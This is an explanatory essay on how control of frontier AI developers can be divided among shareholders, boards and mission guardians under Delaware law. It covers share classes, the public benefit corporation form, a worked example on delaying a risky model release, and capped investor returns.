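# Who controls a frontier AI developer: designing votes and board power for companies with a mission and shareholders

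## How control of a company is divided

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to serve a public mission, and both have raised money from investors who expect a profit. Control of such a company is the power to make its strategic decisions, such as whether to release a model, pause training, sell the company or replace the chief executive. Company law splits that power between shareholders and a board of directors, which appoints executives to run the business. The people who set up a company can change much of this split in its founding documents. A company with a mission can use that freedom to give power to people its investors did not choose.

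OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware, as are most large American companies. Many of Delaware's corporate rules are defaults, which apply unless a company replaces them with its own.

### From shareholders' votes to the chief executive

Shareholders exert power mainly by electing directors. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* requires a company to hold an annual meeting to elect them, and each share carries one vote by default. If thirteen months pass without a meeting, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, to order one.

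The candidates with the most votes win board seats, even if they receive less than half the votes. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216*, part of a free online law textbook, compares this rule to "first past the post". If there is only one candidate for each seat, a single vote in favour is enough. Some boards tighten the rule by having directors sign resignation letters that take effect if their support falls below a set level.

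The default also lets a shareholder with 51% of the votes fill every board seat, even if another shareholder holds the other 49%. A company can give minority shareholders a better chance of winning a seat through cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate. On a nine-seat board, 11% of the votes would then secure one seat.

Once in office, the directors hold the broadest power in the company. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* places the whole business under the board's management or direction. The board acts by a majority vote of the directors present, if a majority of all directors attend. On a board of nine, at least five directors must attend, and if only five do, three of them can bind the company.

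The same statute, which does not mention a chief executive, leaves the choice of officers and the length of their terms to the bylaws or the board. In practice, the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. Executives make the daily decisions under authority the board gives them, and they supply most of the board's information. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, so a board deciding whether a model is safe to release will usually work from an account written by the chief executive's staff.

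Power also runs back up this chain. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time, with or without a reason, but there are two exceptions that matter a great deal for mission control:

- A company can divide its board into as many as three groups and put only one group up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. With three equal groups, a new majority owner needs two annual meetings to win most of the seats.
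- The charter can let one group of shares elect its own directors. Only the holders of those shares can then remove these directors without cause, however many votes the other shareholders have.

Shareholders have no default power to dismiss the chief executive. They would have to replace the directors first.

### Directors' duties and the courts

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, an obligation to use their power for the benefit of those on whose behalf they manage the company. Its two main parts are the duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide, and the duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith and put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation* lets a company shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing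 violations of law.

Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Unless a shareholder who sues overcomes that presumption with evidence, the judge will not consider whether the decision was wise, even if the company lost a lot of money.

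The presumption weakens when directors stand to gain personally. A deal between the company and one of its directors is still safe from challenge if fully informed directors with no stake in it approve it, if shareholders with no stake approve it, or if its terms are fair.

Because of this deference, a frontier AI developer's board can expect to win in court whether it delays a model over safety worries or releases it early to beat a competitor, as long as its directors informed themselves and had no personal stake in the decision. Litigation will therefore rarely settle a dispute about strategy, and the outcome depends far more on who sits on the board.

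### What the charter, the bylaws and a contract can fix

A company comes into existence by filing its charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, with the state. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 102* calls the charter the company's "basic governing document" and describes it as a kind of contract. The charter sets the number of shares the company may issue and the rights of each type. It can also limit the board's powers, give some of them to another person or body, or require a supermajority (a set share of votes above one half) for any decision.

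Changing the charter takes two steps. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires the board to propose the amendment and declare it advisable. Holders of a majority of all outstanding votes must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. According to Open Casebook, shareholders cannot start the process themselves, so the board and the shareholder majority can each veto a change the other wants. A supermajority clause can be repealed only by the same supermajority it requires. For example, if the charter requires 85% of the votes for some action, repealing that requirement also takes 85%.

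The bylaws rank below the charter and cannot contradict it. They usually cover matters such as the number of directors, how meetings are run and the officers' titles. Shareholders can change the bylaws without the board's consent. The charter can also let directors change them, but it cannot take that power away from shareholders. A mission safeguard that exists only in the bylaws is fairly weak, because by default a simple majority of the votes at a meeting can delete it.

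Contracts are the third place to put a control right, though their validity was in doubt until recently. In early 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down many of the promises that the investment bank Moelis & Company had made to its founder in a shareholder agreement. The state legislature responded within six months, according to Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*. Since August 2024 the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers* has expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder not to take certain actions, or to take them only with that shareholder's consent.

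A protective provision is a clause that forbids a company from taking a listed action unless a named group of shareholders consents. It can be in the charter or in a contract, but it is stronger in the charter, because a contract term that conflicts with the charter is unenforceable against the company.

### Shares that separate votes from money

A share normally carries both a vote and a claim on profits. A company can separate the two by creating share classes, which are groups of shares with their own voting and economic rights. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* allows a class to have full, limited or no voting rights.

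Suppose that founders hold 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 million with one vote each. The founders own 10% of the company but cast 100 million of the 190 million votes, or about 53%. A company can also issue shares that usually have no vote. According to a Delaware Supreme Court opinion, Class B shares of Fox Corporation, the television company, carry one vote each, while Class A shares carry none except where the charter or the law grants one.

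Unequal voting can also work against large holders. In 1977 the same court upheld a charter that gave shareholders one vote per share for their first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that. A holder of 1,050 shares would have had 100 votes. Faegre Drinker's *the corporate guide basics to yearly stock holder meetings* summarises the case.

For a company with a mission, the most useful tool is a class of shares that elects directors. Such a class can choose most of the board even if it has almost no economic value, and however little its holder invested. Through special share classes, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. A charter can also tie a class's rights to an outside event, which allows for a sunset clause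 that ends a special voting right after a set time or event.

Delaware law gives holders of a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm the class's powers, preferences or special rights, even if their shares normally have no vote. Courts read this protection narrowly. In 2022 Fox and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, amended their charters to shield officers from certain damages claims. Holders of non-voting shares argued that they deserved a class vote because they had lost a right to sue. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024) reports that the court rejected this argument because the right to sue was not special to their class. A designer who wants a class to have a veto should therefore write it into the charter rather than rely on the statute.

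### Who decides what by default

Mergers follow much the same two steps as charter amendments. Under Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024), the board approves the agreement, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding votes must adopt it. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* makes some exceptions. For example, a company that absorbs a smaller one does not need a vote of its own shareholders if its charter and existing shares stay the same and it issues new shares equal to no more than 20% of its common stock.

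The table sets the main decisions side by side.

| Decision | Who decides | What shareholders vote on | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or withhold a product | The board, which usually leaves it to executives | Nothing | Delaware Code, § 141(a) |
| Issue new shares | The board, up to the number in the charter | Only an increase in that number | Delaware Code, §§ 152 and 161 |
| Merge with another company | The board, then shareholders | The board's agreement, by a majority of outstanding votes, with exceptions | Delaware Code, § 251 |
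| Amend the charter | The board, then shareholders | The board's proposal, by a majority of outstanding votes, plus any class vote | Delaware Code, § 242 |
| Remove a director | Shareholders | The removal itself, by a majority of the votes that can elect directors | Delaware Code, § 141(k) |
| Remove the chief executive | The board, unless the bylaws provide otherwise | Nothing | Delaware Code, § 142 |

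Of these decisions, shareholders can initiate only the removal of a director. They can approve or reject mergers and charter amendments, but only those the board proposes. They have no vote on the release of a model, which is probably the decision that affects the public most.

The board can change who holds a majority by issuing new shares, because existing shareholders have no automatic right to buy them. If a holder has 51 of 100 votes and the board sells ten new voting shares to someone else, the holder then has 51 of 110 votes, about 46%. Stock exchanges require a shareholder vote on some large issues, and a company's charter can require one on others.

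The power to choose directors is therefore the most valuable right in the company. Delaware law reflects this in its definition of a controlling shareholder, which covers anyone who holds a majority of the votes, anyone with the right to name a majority of the board, and anyone with at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have the same power in practice.

### Legal forms and one stock exchange label

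A **nonprofit corporation** can earn a surplus but has no owners to pay it to. In Delaware it typically has no shares, and its members have no claim on its profits or assets. It can still own shares in an ordinary company and vote them.

A **public benefit corporation (PBC)** is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Shareholders still elect the board, so the form changes what directors must consider without changing who controls the company.

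In a **purpose trust**, trustees hold property for a stated aim, which can include keeping a company to its mission, rather than for named people as in an ordinary trust. Because there is no beneficiary to complain if the trustees neglect that aim, the trust document usually has to name someone who can enforce it.

Under New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules, a **controlled company** is a listed company in which one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. It is not required to have a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees on pay and nominations.

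### The groups that could hold control

A nonprofit is legally committed to the mission and has no owners who expect a return. Independent trustees bring outside judgment and, if the design works, have no financial stake in their decisions. Either can serve as a mission guardian, a person or body that investors did not choose and that has the power to put the mission above investors' wishes. Founders and executives know the technology and the business, and can decide quickly. Employees do the work and often learn how a model behaves before the board does. Outside investors supply the capital that training requires and press the company to spend it well. Business partners, mostly cloud and chip companies, provide computing power and a route to customers. Employees, investors and partners also have informal power, which comes from supplying labour, money or computing power rather than from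 a vote, and they keep it even when the charter gives them no say.

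## Mission or shareholder value: deciding which decisions to protect

A board that pursues profit and a board that pursues a mission would make most decisions the same way. Both want products that work and enough cash to pay the staff. Special control rights make a company slower to act and harder to finance, so a designer should first identify the decisions on which the two boards would disagree and people outside the company would bear the consequences.

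### The case for shareholder control

Profit is a single goal that outsiders can measure. If a chief executive promises higher profit and it falls, shareholders can see this in the accounts and vote out the directors who kept her. A board that must also serve humanity can describe almost any poor result as a sacrifice for the mission. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, want companies to pursue more than profit but concede that ethical aims can disguise self-interested behaviour. This is a greater concern when investors cannot remove the people in charge. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for letting self-appointed mission guardians decide how much profit to give up.

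*Ownership and Organizational Form*, by the legal scholar Hansmann (2006), defines a company's owners as the people who hold both the right to control it and the right to its net earnings. People who have control but no claim on the earnings have little reason to run the company efficiently.

Shareholder control also makes capital cheaper. Investors pay less for a share if someone else can give away the profit it would have earned. Suppose a company needs $10 billion. If investors value it at $100 billion, including the new money, it has to sell them 10% of itself. If they value it at $80 billion, it has to sell 12.5%. A frontier AI developer that raises money every year would have to sell a larger stake each time. Weiss (2026) warns that unusual structures may deter talent as well as capital. Borrowing is a poor alternative, because a company financed by long-term loans can gamble with the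 lenders' money or pay it out to its owners. Hansmann explains shareholder ownership partly as a remedy for this, because it makes the people who supply the capital the owners, so the company no longer gains by exploiting them.

Hansmann's other argument bears directly on any plan to share control among several groups. Owners who want different things spend time informing each other, bargaining and building coalitions. They may then decide badly, since a majority vote follows the median owner even when a minority stands to lose far more, and owners who control the agenda can tilt the result. Hansmann finds signs of these costs in the kinds of firm that exist:

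- Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although selling several would spread their risk.
- Employee-owned firms usually belong to one kind of worker, such as the drivers of a bus company or the senior lawyers of a law firm.
- Leading law firms often used to divide profits strictly by partners' age, which gave nobody a financial reason to work harder but avoided quarrels over pay.

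When a firm has only two or three owners, they often have different interests, because a group that small can negotiate. This is rare in large firms. A developer that gave board seats to trustees, employees, investors and a cloud supplier would break this pattern. Hansmann infers the costs of mixing interests from the pattern and does not measure them, so his argument is a reason for caution but not proof that such a board would fail.

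### The case for mission control

Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* predicts that the form of organisation that survives in any activity is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. The success of shareholder-controlled companies counts in their favour by this test, but the price customers pay may not reflect harm to other people.

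Hansmann's method for finding a firm's best owners has the same gap. For each group that deals with the firm, he adds the cost of having that group as owners to the costs that all the groups would then bear in their contracts with the firm. The group with the lowest total should own it. The total covers investors, workers, customers and suppliers, but not outsiders, such as a hospital that never dealt with an AI developer and loses its records in a cyberattack carried out with the developer's model.

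The hospital's loss reduces the developer's profit only if someone makes the developer pay. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to one model, the damage may exceed the company's assets, and shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A board that maximises profit therefore has reason to count only the harm the company expects to pay for.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should make money within the law and ethical custom, and leave other social aims to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales agree with him about charity, because shareholders can donate the money themselves if the company doesn't. They disagree with him when the same act produces both the profit and the damage. A Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings may achieve less by spending her dividend on gun control than Walmart would by not selling high-capacity magazines.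 The problem is even clearer when an AI developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because shareholders can't get the copies back by donating money.

Hart and Zingales also doubt that governments can deal with all the remaining harm, because politics works imperfectly and some duties, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation.

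The nonprofit form offers a partial answer. Hansmann explains it as a response to promises that buyers cannot check. Someone who pays Oxfam to feed famine victims cannot see whether the food arrives, but a rule against paying out earnings gives the managers less reason to cheat. The public is in a similar position when a developer promises to be careful. This is a reason to give some decisions to people who gain nothing from profit, although they also have a weaker incentive to run the company well.

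### A worked example: delaying a release

This example uses invented numbers. A developer has finished a model and could delay its release for more safety work. Immediate release carries a 2% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm to others, of which the company would pay at most $20 billion. Delay would remove that risk but cost the company $3 billion in profit.

| | Profit-maximising board | Mission board |
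|---|---|---|
| Gain from immediate release | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected loss the board counts | 2% of $20 billion = $0.4 billion | 2% of $500 billion = $10 billion |
| Net result of release | Gain of $2.6 billion | Loss of $7 billion |
| Decision | Release | Delay |

The boards agree on every fact but decide differently. The mission board delays if the chance of an accident is above 0.6%, while the profit-maximising board delays only if it is above 15%, so they would disagree at any risk between those two levels.

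A mission board will sometimes choose release. If delay also withheld $8 billion in benefits from users, the total gain from immediate release would be $11 billion, more than the expected harm. If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, delay prevents only part of the harm, and that part must be at least 30% of the total to justify the lost profit. Hart and Zingales raise this problem for a company whose competitor has already chosen the harmful technology, and they leave open whether it is acceptable to do damage that others would do anyway.

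The profit-maximising board might delay to protect the company's reputation. At a 2% risk, it would delay if an accident would cost the company more than $150 billion, with $20 billion of that in liability and the rest in lost business. A very valuable developer could lose that much, but even certain bankruptcy after an accident would not deter the shareholders of a developer worth $100 billion, because they have too little to lose. Where reputation does matter, the law leaves directors free to act on it. Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing, raised the price of a medicine fifty-fold and cited a duty to maximise shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales reply that he could have refused to raise the price, without fear of a lawsuit, by pointing to the damage to the company's name.

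**Regulation** can remove the disagreement. Both boards would delay the release if a law required the extra safety work, if releasing early carried a charge of more than $2.6 billion, or if the liability limit were above $150 billion and the company could pay that much. Strine (2025) stresses external regulation as the way to balance the benefits and risks of corporate AI, and warns against letting corporations undermine it. A company in a well-regulated field needs fewer mission safeguards of its own.

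**Diversified investors** may want to delay a release for purely financial reasons. Release adds $2.6 billion to the developer's expected value but leaves $9.6 billion of expected harm uncompensated. If more than 27% of that harm falls on other listed companies, an investor who owns the same small fraction of every listed company loses more than she gains. This calculation works for a banking crash but works badly for deaths or lost privacy, which may barely move share prices. Hart and Zingales add that managers who serve such investors may stop competing with each other and charge customers more.

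### Would shareholders vote for the mission?

Shareholders may care about harm that doesn't affect their portfolios. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage would not want her company to do the same. They argue that companies should maximise shareholders' welfare, which includes their ethical concerns, rather than the market value of their shares.

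In their model, each shareholder gives harm to others a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that she minds a dollar of harm as much as a dollar of lost profit. She feels responsible only for the part of the harm that matches her stake. She votes for the cleaner option if:

weight on harm > profit given up ÷ harm avoided

Hart and Zingales compare a company that earns $150 and does $60 of damage with one that earns $100 and does none. The clean option gives up $50 of profit to avoid $60 of damage, so shareholders would vote for it if they give a dollar of harm to others more than five sixths (about 83%) of the weight they give a dollar of profit. In the delay example, the company gives up $2.6 billion to avoid $9.6 billion of harm it would not pay for, so a weight above 27% is enough, and shareholders with moderate concern for strangers would choose delay.

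The same shareholders might still sell the company to someone who would release the model. Suppose investors value the company at $100 if it doesn't release the model. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and announces that, if he wins, he will force any remaining shareholders to sell at $110. Each small shareholder knows her choice won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it and takes the $120. The bidder then releases the model and owns a company worth $150. Nobody profits from the reverse deal, because a buyer who pays $150 for a company that plans to release the model and then cancels the release is left with a company worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

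They acknowledge that this kind of takeover has become difficult in the United States. Delaware court decisions restrict offers that pay much less to shareholders who hold out, and companies use a defence called a poison pill, which in effect makes a bidder win a vote first. The model also assumes that people feel responsible for harm they cause but not for harm they fail to prevent. Shareholders who acted only as they would want everyone to act could refuse the bid even if their own choice would not change the outcome.

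There is some encouraging evidence that a developer could entrust its mission to shareholder votes. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including pressure for actions that may reduce market value. But several obstacles remain.

Shareholders have no default vote on product releases. They also struggle to get their own proposals about releases onto the ballot, because federal rules have long let companies leave out proposals about ordinary business. The rules make an exception for significant policy questions, which has led to frequent litigation. In 1951 a federal court let Greyhound exclude a proposal to desegregate its buses.

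Shareholders who care about ethical questions may not be the ones casting the votes. Institutions held 60% of American public equity by 2017, and many asset managers believe they have a duty to seek the highest return. Hart and Zingales propose that funds poll their investors, or that new index funds commit to voting a certain way on stated ethical questions. Private companies have a different problem. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that the Hart and Zingales argument relies on ordinary savers, whereas start-ups raise money from wealthy individuals and institutions. It adds that employees and suppliers who hold shares can push for profit as hard as any investor. Ordinary savers can now buy shares in at least one developer, since Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share in November 2026, according to a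 *Financial Times* headline listed by CLS Blue Sky Blog.

The hardest obstacle to protecting a mission through shareholder votes is that shareholders may lack the knowledge to decide. Hart and Zingales recommend votes on matters of individual preference, such as whether to sell a certain weapon, and not on matters of managerial expertise. Whether a model is safe to release depends on test results that the company may be unable to publish without helping attackers, and the company may have to decide within days. Shareholders could sensibly vote on a standing policy, such as releasing no model that has failed an independent laboratory's test. But the majority can still change whenever shares change hands, and Hart and Zingales accept that a founder who relies on voting must trust future shareholders to share her values. Votes can support a mission, but a developer that expects profit-minded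 investors needs another safeguard too.

### Wrong aims and honest mistakes

Any safeguard gives someone a decision to make, and that person may want the wrong thing or may mean well but make a mistake. The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire call losses from the first failure conflict costs and losses from the second competence costs. Each includes the expense of trying to prevent the failure. Investors and managers both produce both kinds of cost, and moving control from one group to the other reduces some costs while adding others, so the best division of control varies from company to company.

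Goshen and Squire count losses to the company. For a developer with a mission, the same distinction can cover harm to outsiders.

| Who judges the risk | Why they might want the wrong thing | Why they might err |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | Their wealth and standing depend on successful launches | They know the model best but may be overconfident about it |
| Independent trustees or nonprofit directors | They have no stake in profit but may protect their own positions | They work part-time and depend on other people's tests |
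| Dispersed shareholders | They receive the profit and bear little of the harm | They see little inside information and have little reason to study it |

In the delay example, an executive with a large shareholding might release the model despite knowing that the risk is 2%. A trustee with no shares might also release it, because the executive's staff reported a risk of 0.5%, just under the level at which a mission board would delay. The harm is the same in both cases. Taking the decision away from people with a financial stake would address the first, but in the second the trustee needs better information.

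Outsiders also struggle to judge the people they oversee. Goshen and Squire describe an investor who knows little about stocks and so hires a stock-picker. When the portfolio does badly, the investor's ignorance makes it hard to tell whether the stock-picker did poor work or was unlucky, so he may dismiss a good stock-picker or keep a poor one. Trustees face the same problem when a chief executive tells them that a worrying test result came from a faulty test.

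Independent experts can narrow the gap. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from competent experts, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this protection does not cover blind reliance. A cautious board would hire evaluators who do not report to the chief executive and keep checking their work.

Giving investors more influence also has drawbacks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024) gives the example of activist shareholders who demand that a company borrow money to buy back its shares. At an AI developer, that debt could leave less money for safety work.

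### Sorting the decisions

People designing a company's governance can rank its strategic decisions by how sharply mission and profit could conflict. The conflict is greatest when the company keeps the gain, others bear the harm, and nobody can reverse the decision.

| Decision | How sharply mission and profit can part | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model that could do very large harm, or publish its weights | Very sharply | The company earns the revenue and pays for little of the harm; it cannot recall published weights |
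| Pause training for safety reasons | Very sharply | The company may lose its lead at once, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders |
| Change the mission or the rules that protect it | Very sharply | One amendment can free every later board to put profit first |
| Sell the company or merge it | Sharply | A buyer who ignores harm to others can offer the highest price |
| Replace the chief executive | Sharply in some cases | Both boards want a capable leader, but a commercially successful one may hide risks |
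| Accept capital or computing power with conditions attached | Moderately | The deal may pay for the mission and also give the supplier leverage over it |
| Set the budget for safety and security | Moderately | Security also protects trade secrets, but much safety research benefits people who never pay for it |
| Set prices, add ordinary features, hire staff | Slightly | Customers and employees can usually go elsewhere |
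| Give money to charity | Slightly | Shareholders can donate the money themselves |

The case for special protection is strongest for the decisions in the top four rows. Control over who serves as chief executive needs separate consideration, because a mission guardian who can forbid a release but cannot dismiss the chief executive preparing it will depend on the chief executive's cooperation. The decisions in the lower rows can stay with the ordinary board, since requiring several groups to consent to more decisions adds to the bargaining costs Hansmann describes.

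Courts give some help with two of these decisions. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that they already examine whether a board took its job seriously when it sold the company or fired the chief executive, and that they could learn to do the same for decisions about AI. But such a review would not stop a careful board from choosing the $2.6 billion.

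## Choosing the legal form and the directors' duty

A careful board can lawfully choose the $2.6 billion. The company's legal form determines whether the board can give up that sum to protect strangers with as little legal risk, because the form sets whose interests the directors must serve and who can sue them. The table applies four forms to the delay example.

| Form | Whose interests directors must serve | Can they choose delay? | Who can sue over the choice |
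|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The company and its shareholders | Yes, if they can defend it as good for shareholders in the long run | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, people affected by the company, and a stated public benefit | Yes, openly, but they can also choose release | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
| Limited liability company | Whoever its operating agreement names | Yes, if the agreement allows it | The owners, if the agreement leaves them a duty to enforce |
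| Nonprofit parent | The nonprofit's purpose | Yes, because the purpose comes first | Usually the nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general |

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so a nonprofit parent needs a subsidiary in one of the other forms to raise money from investors. OpenAI's subsidiary was a limited liability company (LLC) until its 2025 restructuring and is now a PBC.

The owners of an LLC can expand, restrict or abolish the managers' duties in the operating agreement. OpenAI used this freedom to bind its subsidiary to the nonprofit's mission. But only about 6% of American start-ups backed by venture capital were LLCs between 2013 and 2020, according to an estimate cited in Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. By default, an LLC's profits and losses pass to its owners for tax purposes, which creates problems for many venture funds and for employees who hold shares.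 An LLC would also probably have to become a corporation before listing on a stock exchange.

Directors of an ordinary corporation can consider the interests of employees, customers and the public if doing so serves long-term shareholder value. They generally may not do so when they are about to sell the company for cash, because the shareholders will no longer have a long-term stake in it. The PBC statute contains no such exception for cash sales, so the choice between the two forms may matter most when a buyer who cares less about safety makes a high offer.

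### The Delaware public benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute does not rank or assign weights to the three interests that directors must balance.

**Directors have broad protection.** A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the delay example, a board could pass this test whether it released the model or held it back.

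If a director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance the interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. The charter can therefore shield the director from paying damages for that failure. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict over the balance unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation, so a founder with a large shareholding can usually vote on a model release and keep this protection. A designer who wants a stricter duty can write one into the charter, though it might make good directors harder to recruit.

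**The reporting duty** is light. At least once every two years, the company must give its shareholders the objectives the board set for the public benefit, the standards the board chose to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company does not have to publish the report. The charter or bylaws can require more frequent reports, publication, or certification by an outside body. For a frontier AI developer, requiring an annual public report checked by an independent evaluator would be an inexpensive improvement, and the requirement would be safer in the charter than in the bylaws.

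**The right to sue** over the balance belongs only to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In an unlisted developer worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need shares worth about $2 billion. In a listed one, $2 million would be enough, which is about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83. Listing makes a suit much easier to bring, but the suit might not serve the mission, because a hedge fund that thinks the board gave up too much profit can use the same right.

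No one else can sue to enforce the balance, including employees, customers, people harmed by a model and members of the public. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. An injured person may still have an ordinary claim for her own losses.

**Dropping PBC status** no longer takes a special vote in Delaware. A company becomes a PBC by amending its charter, as Open Casebook explains, and it can stop being one the same way, by a majority of the outstanding votes. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section on "votes required" for certain amendments and mergers, which the current statute does not contain. A designer can make the change harder again by writing a supermajority requirement into the charter or giving a mission guardian a veto. A guardian that controls the board already has some protection, since the board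 must propose the change.

### Do directors need a special form?

Weiss argues that ordinary corporate law already lets directors take safety seriously. An unsafe product can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and tougher regulation, so a board can usually present caution as good business. A shareholder who challenges the decision in court has to show bad faith or a decision so irrational that it wasted the company's assets. Some scholars conclude that courts cannot in practice enforce a duty to maximise shareholder wealth unless directors admit to ignoring it.

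Weiss adds that investors can promise in advance not to sue. In 2023 Delaware's Court of Chancery accepted such a promise in principle, if it was reasonable and narrowly tailored to a specific transaction. Venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals.

Defenders of the PBC reply that directors respond to more than the threat of losing a lawsuit. Weiss quotes Anthropic's explanation of its structure, which stresses that directors of an ordinary company are legally accountable to shareholders and that all the main mechanisms of accountability push them towards shareholders' financial interests. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites Hart and Zingales's related point that boards believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value and act on that belief even without a takeover threat. A charter that sets out a different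 duty should at least correct this mistaken belief.

The delay example shows where Weiss's argument is weakest. The board expects release to make the company $2.6 billion richer, even after liability. To justify delay, directors of an ordinary corporation would have to find a commercial reason, such as damage to the company's reputation, and they may not believe the damage is large enough, whereas directors of a PBC can record their real reason in the minutes. Promises not to sue would not solve this problem, since Weiss accepts that they cannot protect directors who deliberately sacrifice shareholders' wealth. Venture capitalists' reluctance to sue also matters less once a company is listed, because public shareholders have no future deals with founders to protect.

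PBC status can also support a mission guardian's other rights. In an ordinary corporation, a shareholder might argue that directors breached their duty by giving a safety-minded guardian a veto. Weiss thinks such a suit would probably fail, and it would be even weaker against a PBC, whose directors must consider the public interest.

The form does much less to restrain directors who neglect the mission. In 2025 the open letter *Not for Private Gain* urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring, and a follow-up letter called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice". Weiss knows of no reported Delaware suit that tried to enforce such an obligation. He answers that a company of any form can give a guardian vetoes through its charter or a contract. That is true, but the protection then comes from the veto and not from the form.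 The PBC is still a sensible choice for a developer with a mission, because it gives directors a safer way to put the mission first and is close enough to an ordinary corporation that investors know what they are buying. Start-ups rarely use it, however. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, when venture capitalists made about 50,000 investments in total.

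### Capping investors' returns

A company can also try to change what its investors want. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which could pay investors and employees only up to a fixed limit. Everything above the limit would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. Press reports put the cap on Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion at 20 times, or $20 billion.

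Suppose an investor put in $10 million under the 100-times cap. If her stake later entitled her to $600 million, she would keep all of it. If it entitled her to $1.5 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million.

OpenAI used the cap to try to ensure that most of the value it might create would benefit everyone, and that investors and employees would balance commercial success with safety. The idea behind the second aim is that people will give up some money for the public good, but are less likely to when the possible gain is enormous.

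A cap of 100 times is too high to affect most decisions, as critics pointed out at the time. But investors seem to have expected the caps to matter eventually. Reuters reported that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap within two years. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, it announced that everyone with a stake in the company now held ordinary shares that rise in value in proportion to its success. Weiss takes this as a sign that OpenAI had removed or changed the caps, while the news site Transformer reported that they were gone.

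The first of Weiss's two objections to caps is that many investors in AI companies profit in other ways. A cloud company may want early access to a model, customers for its data centres or a look at a new market, and a cap on its payout does not limit these gains. In 2023, up to mid-October, corporate investors took part in deals that supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups. In a survey of 79 corporate venture capital units, only 11% said they put financial returns ahead of strategic aims. Executives can have outside interests too. OpenAI reportedly did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, held stakes, including the fusion energy start-up Helion.

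Weiss's other objection is that a capped investor may become more averse to risk, even when the risky choice would make the company safer. He imagines a start-up worth $100 million with two equal shareholders, each of whom can veto safety decisions. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because of its cost. On average it adds $5 million, so an uncapped shareholder gains $2.5 million. The result for the other shareholder depends on his cap:

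| Cap on his payout | Payout if the company's value falls | Payout if it rises | Average change from building the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | Loss of $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | Gain of $2.5 million |

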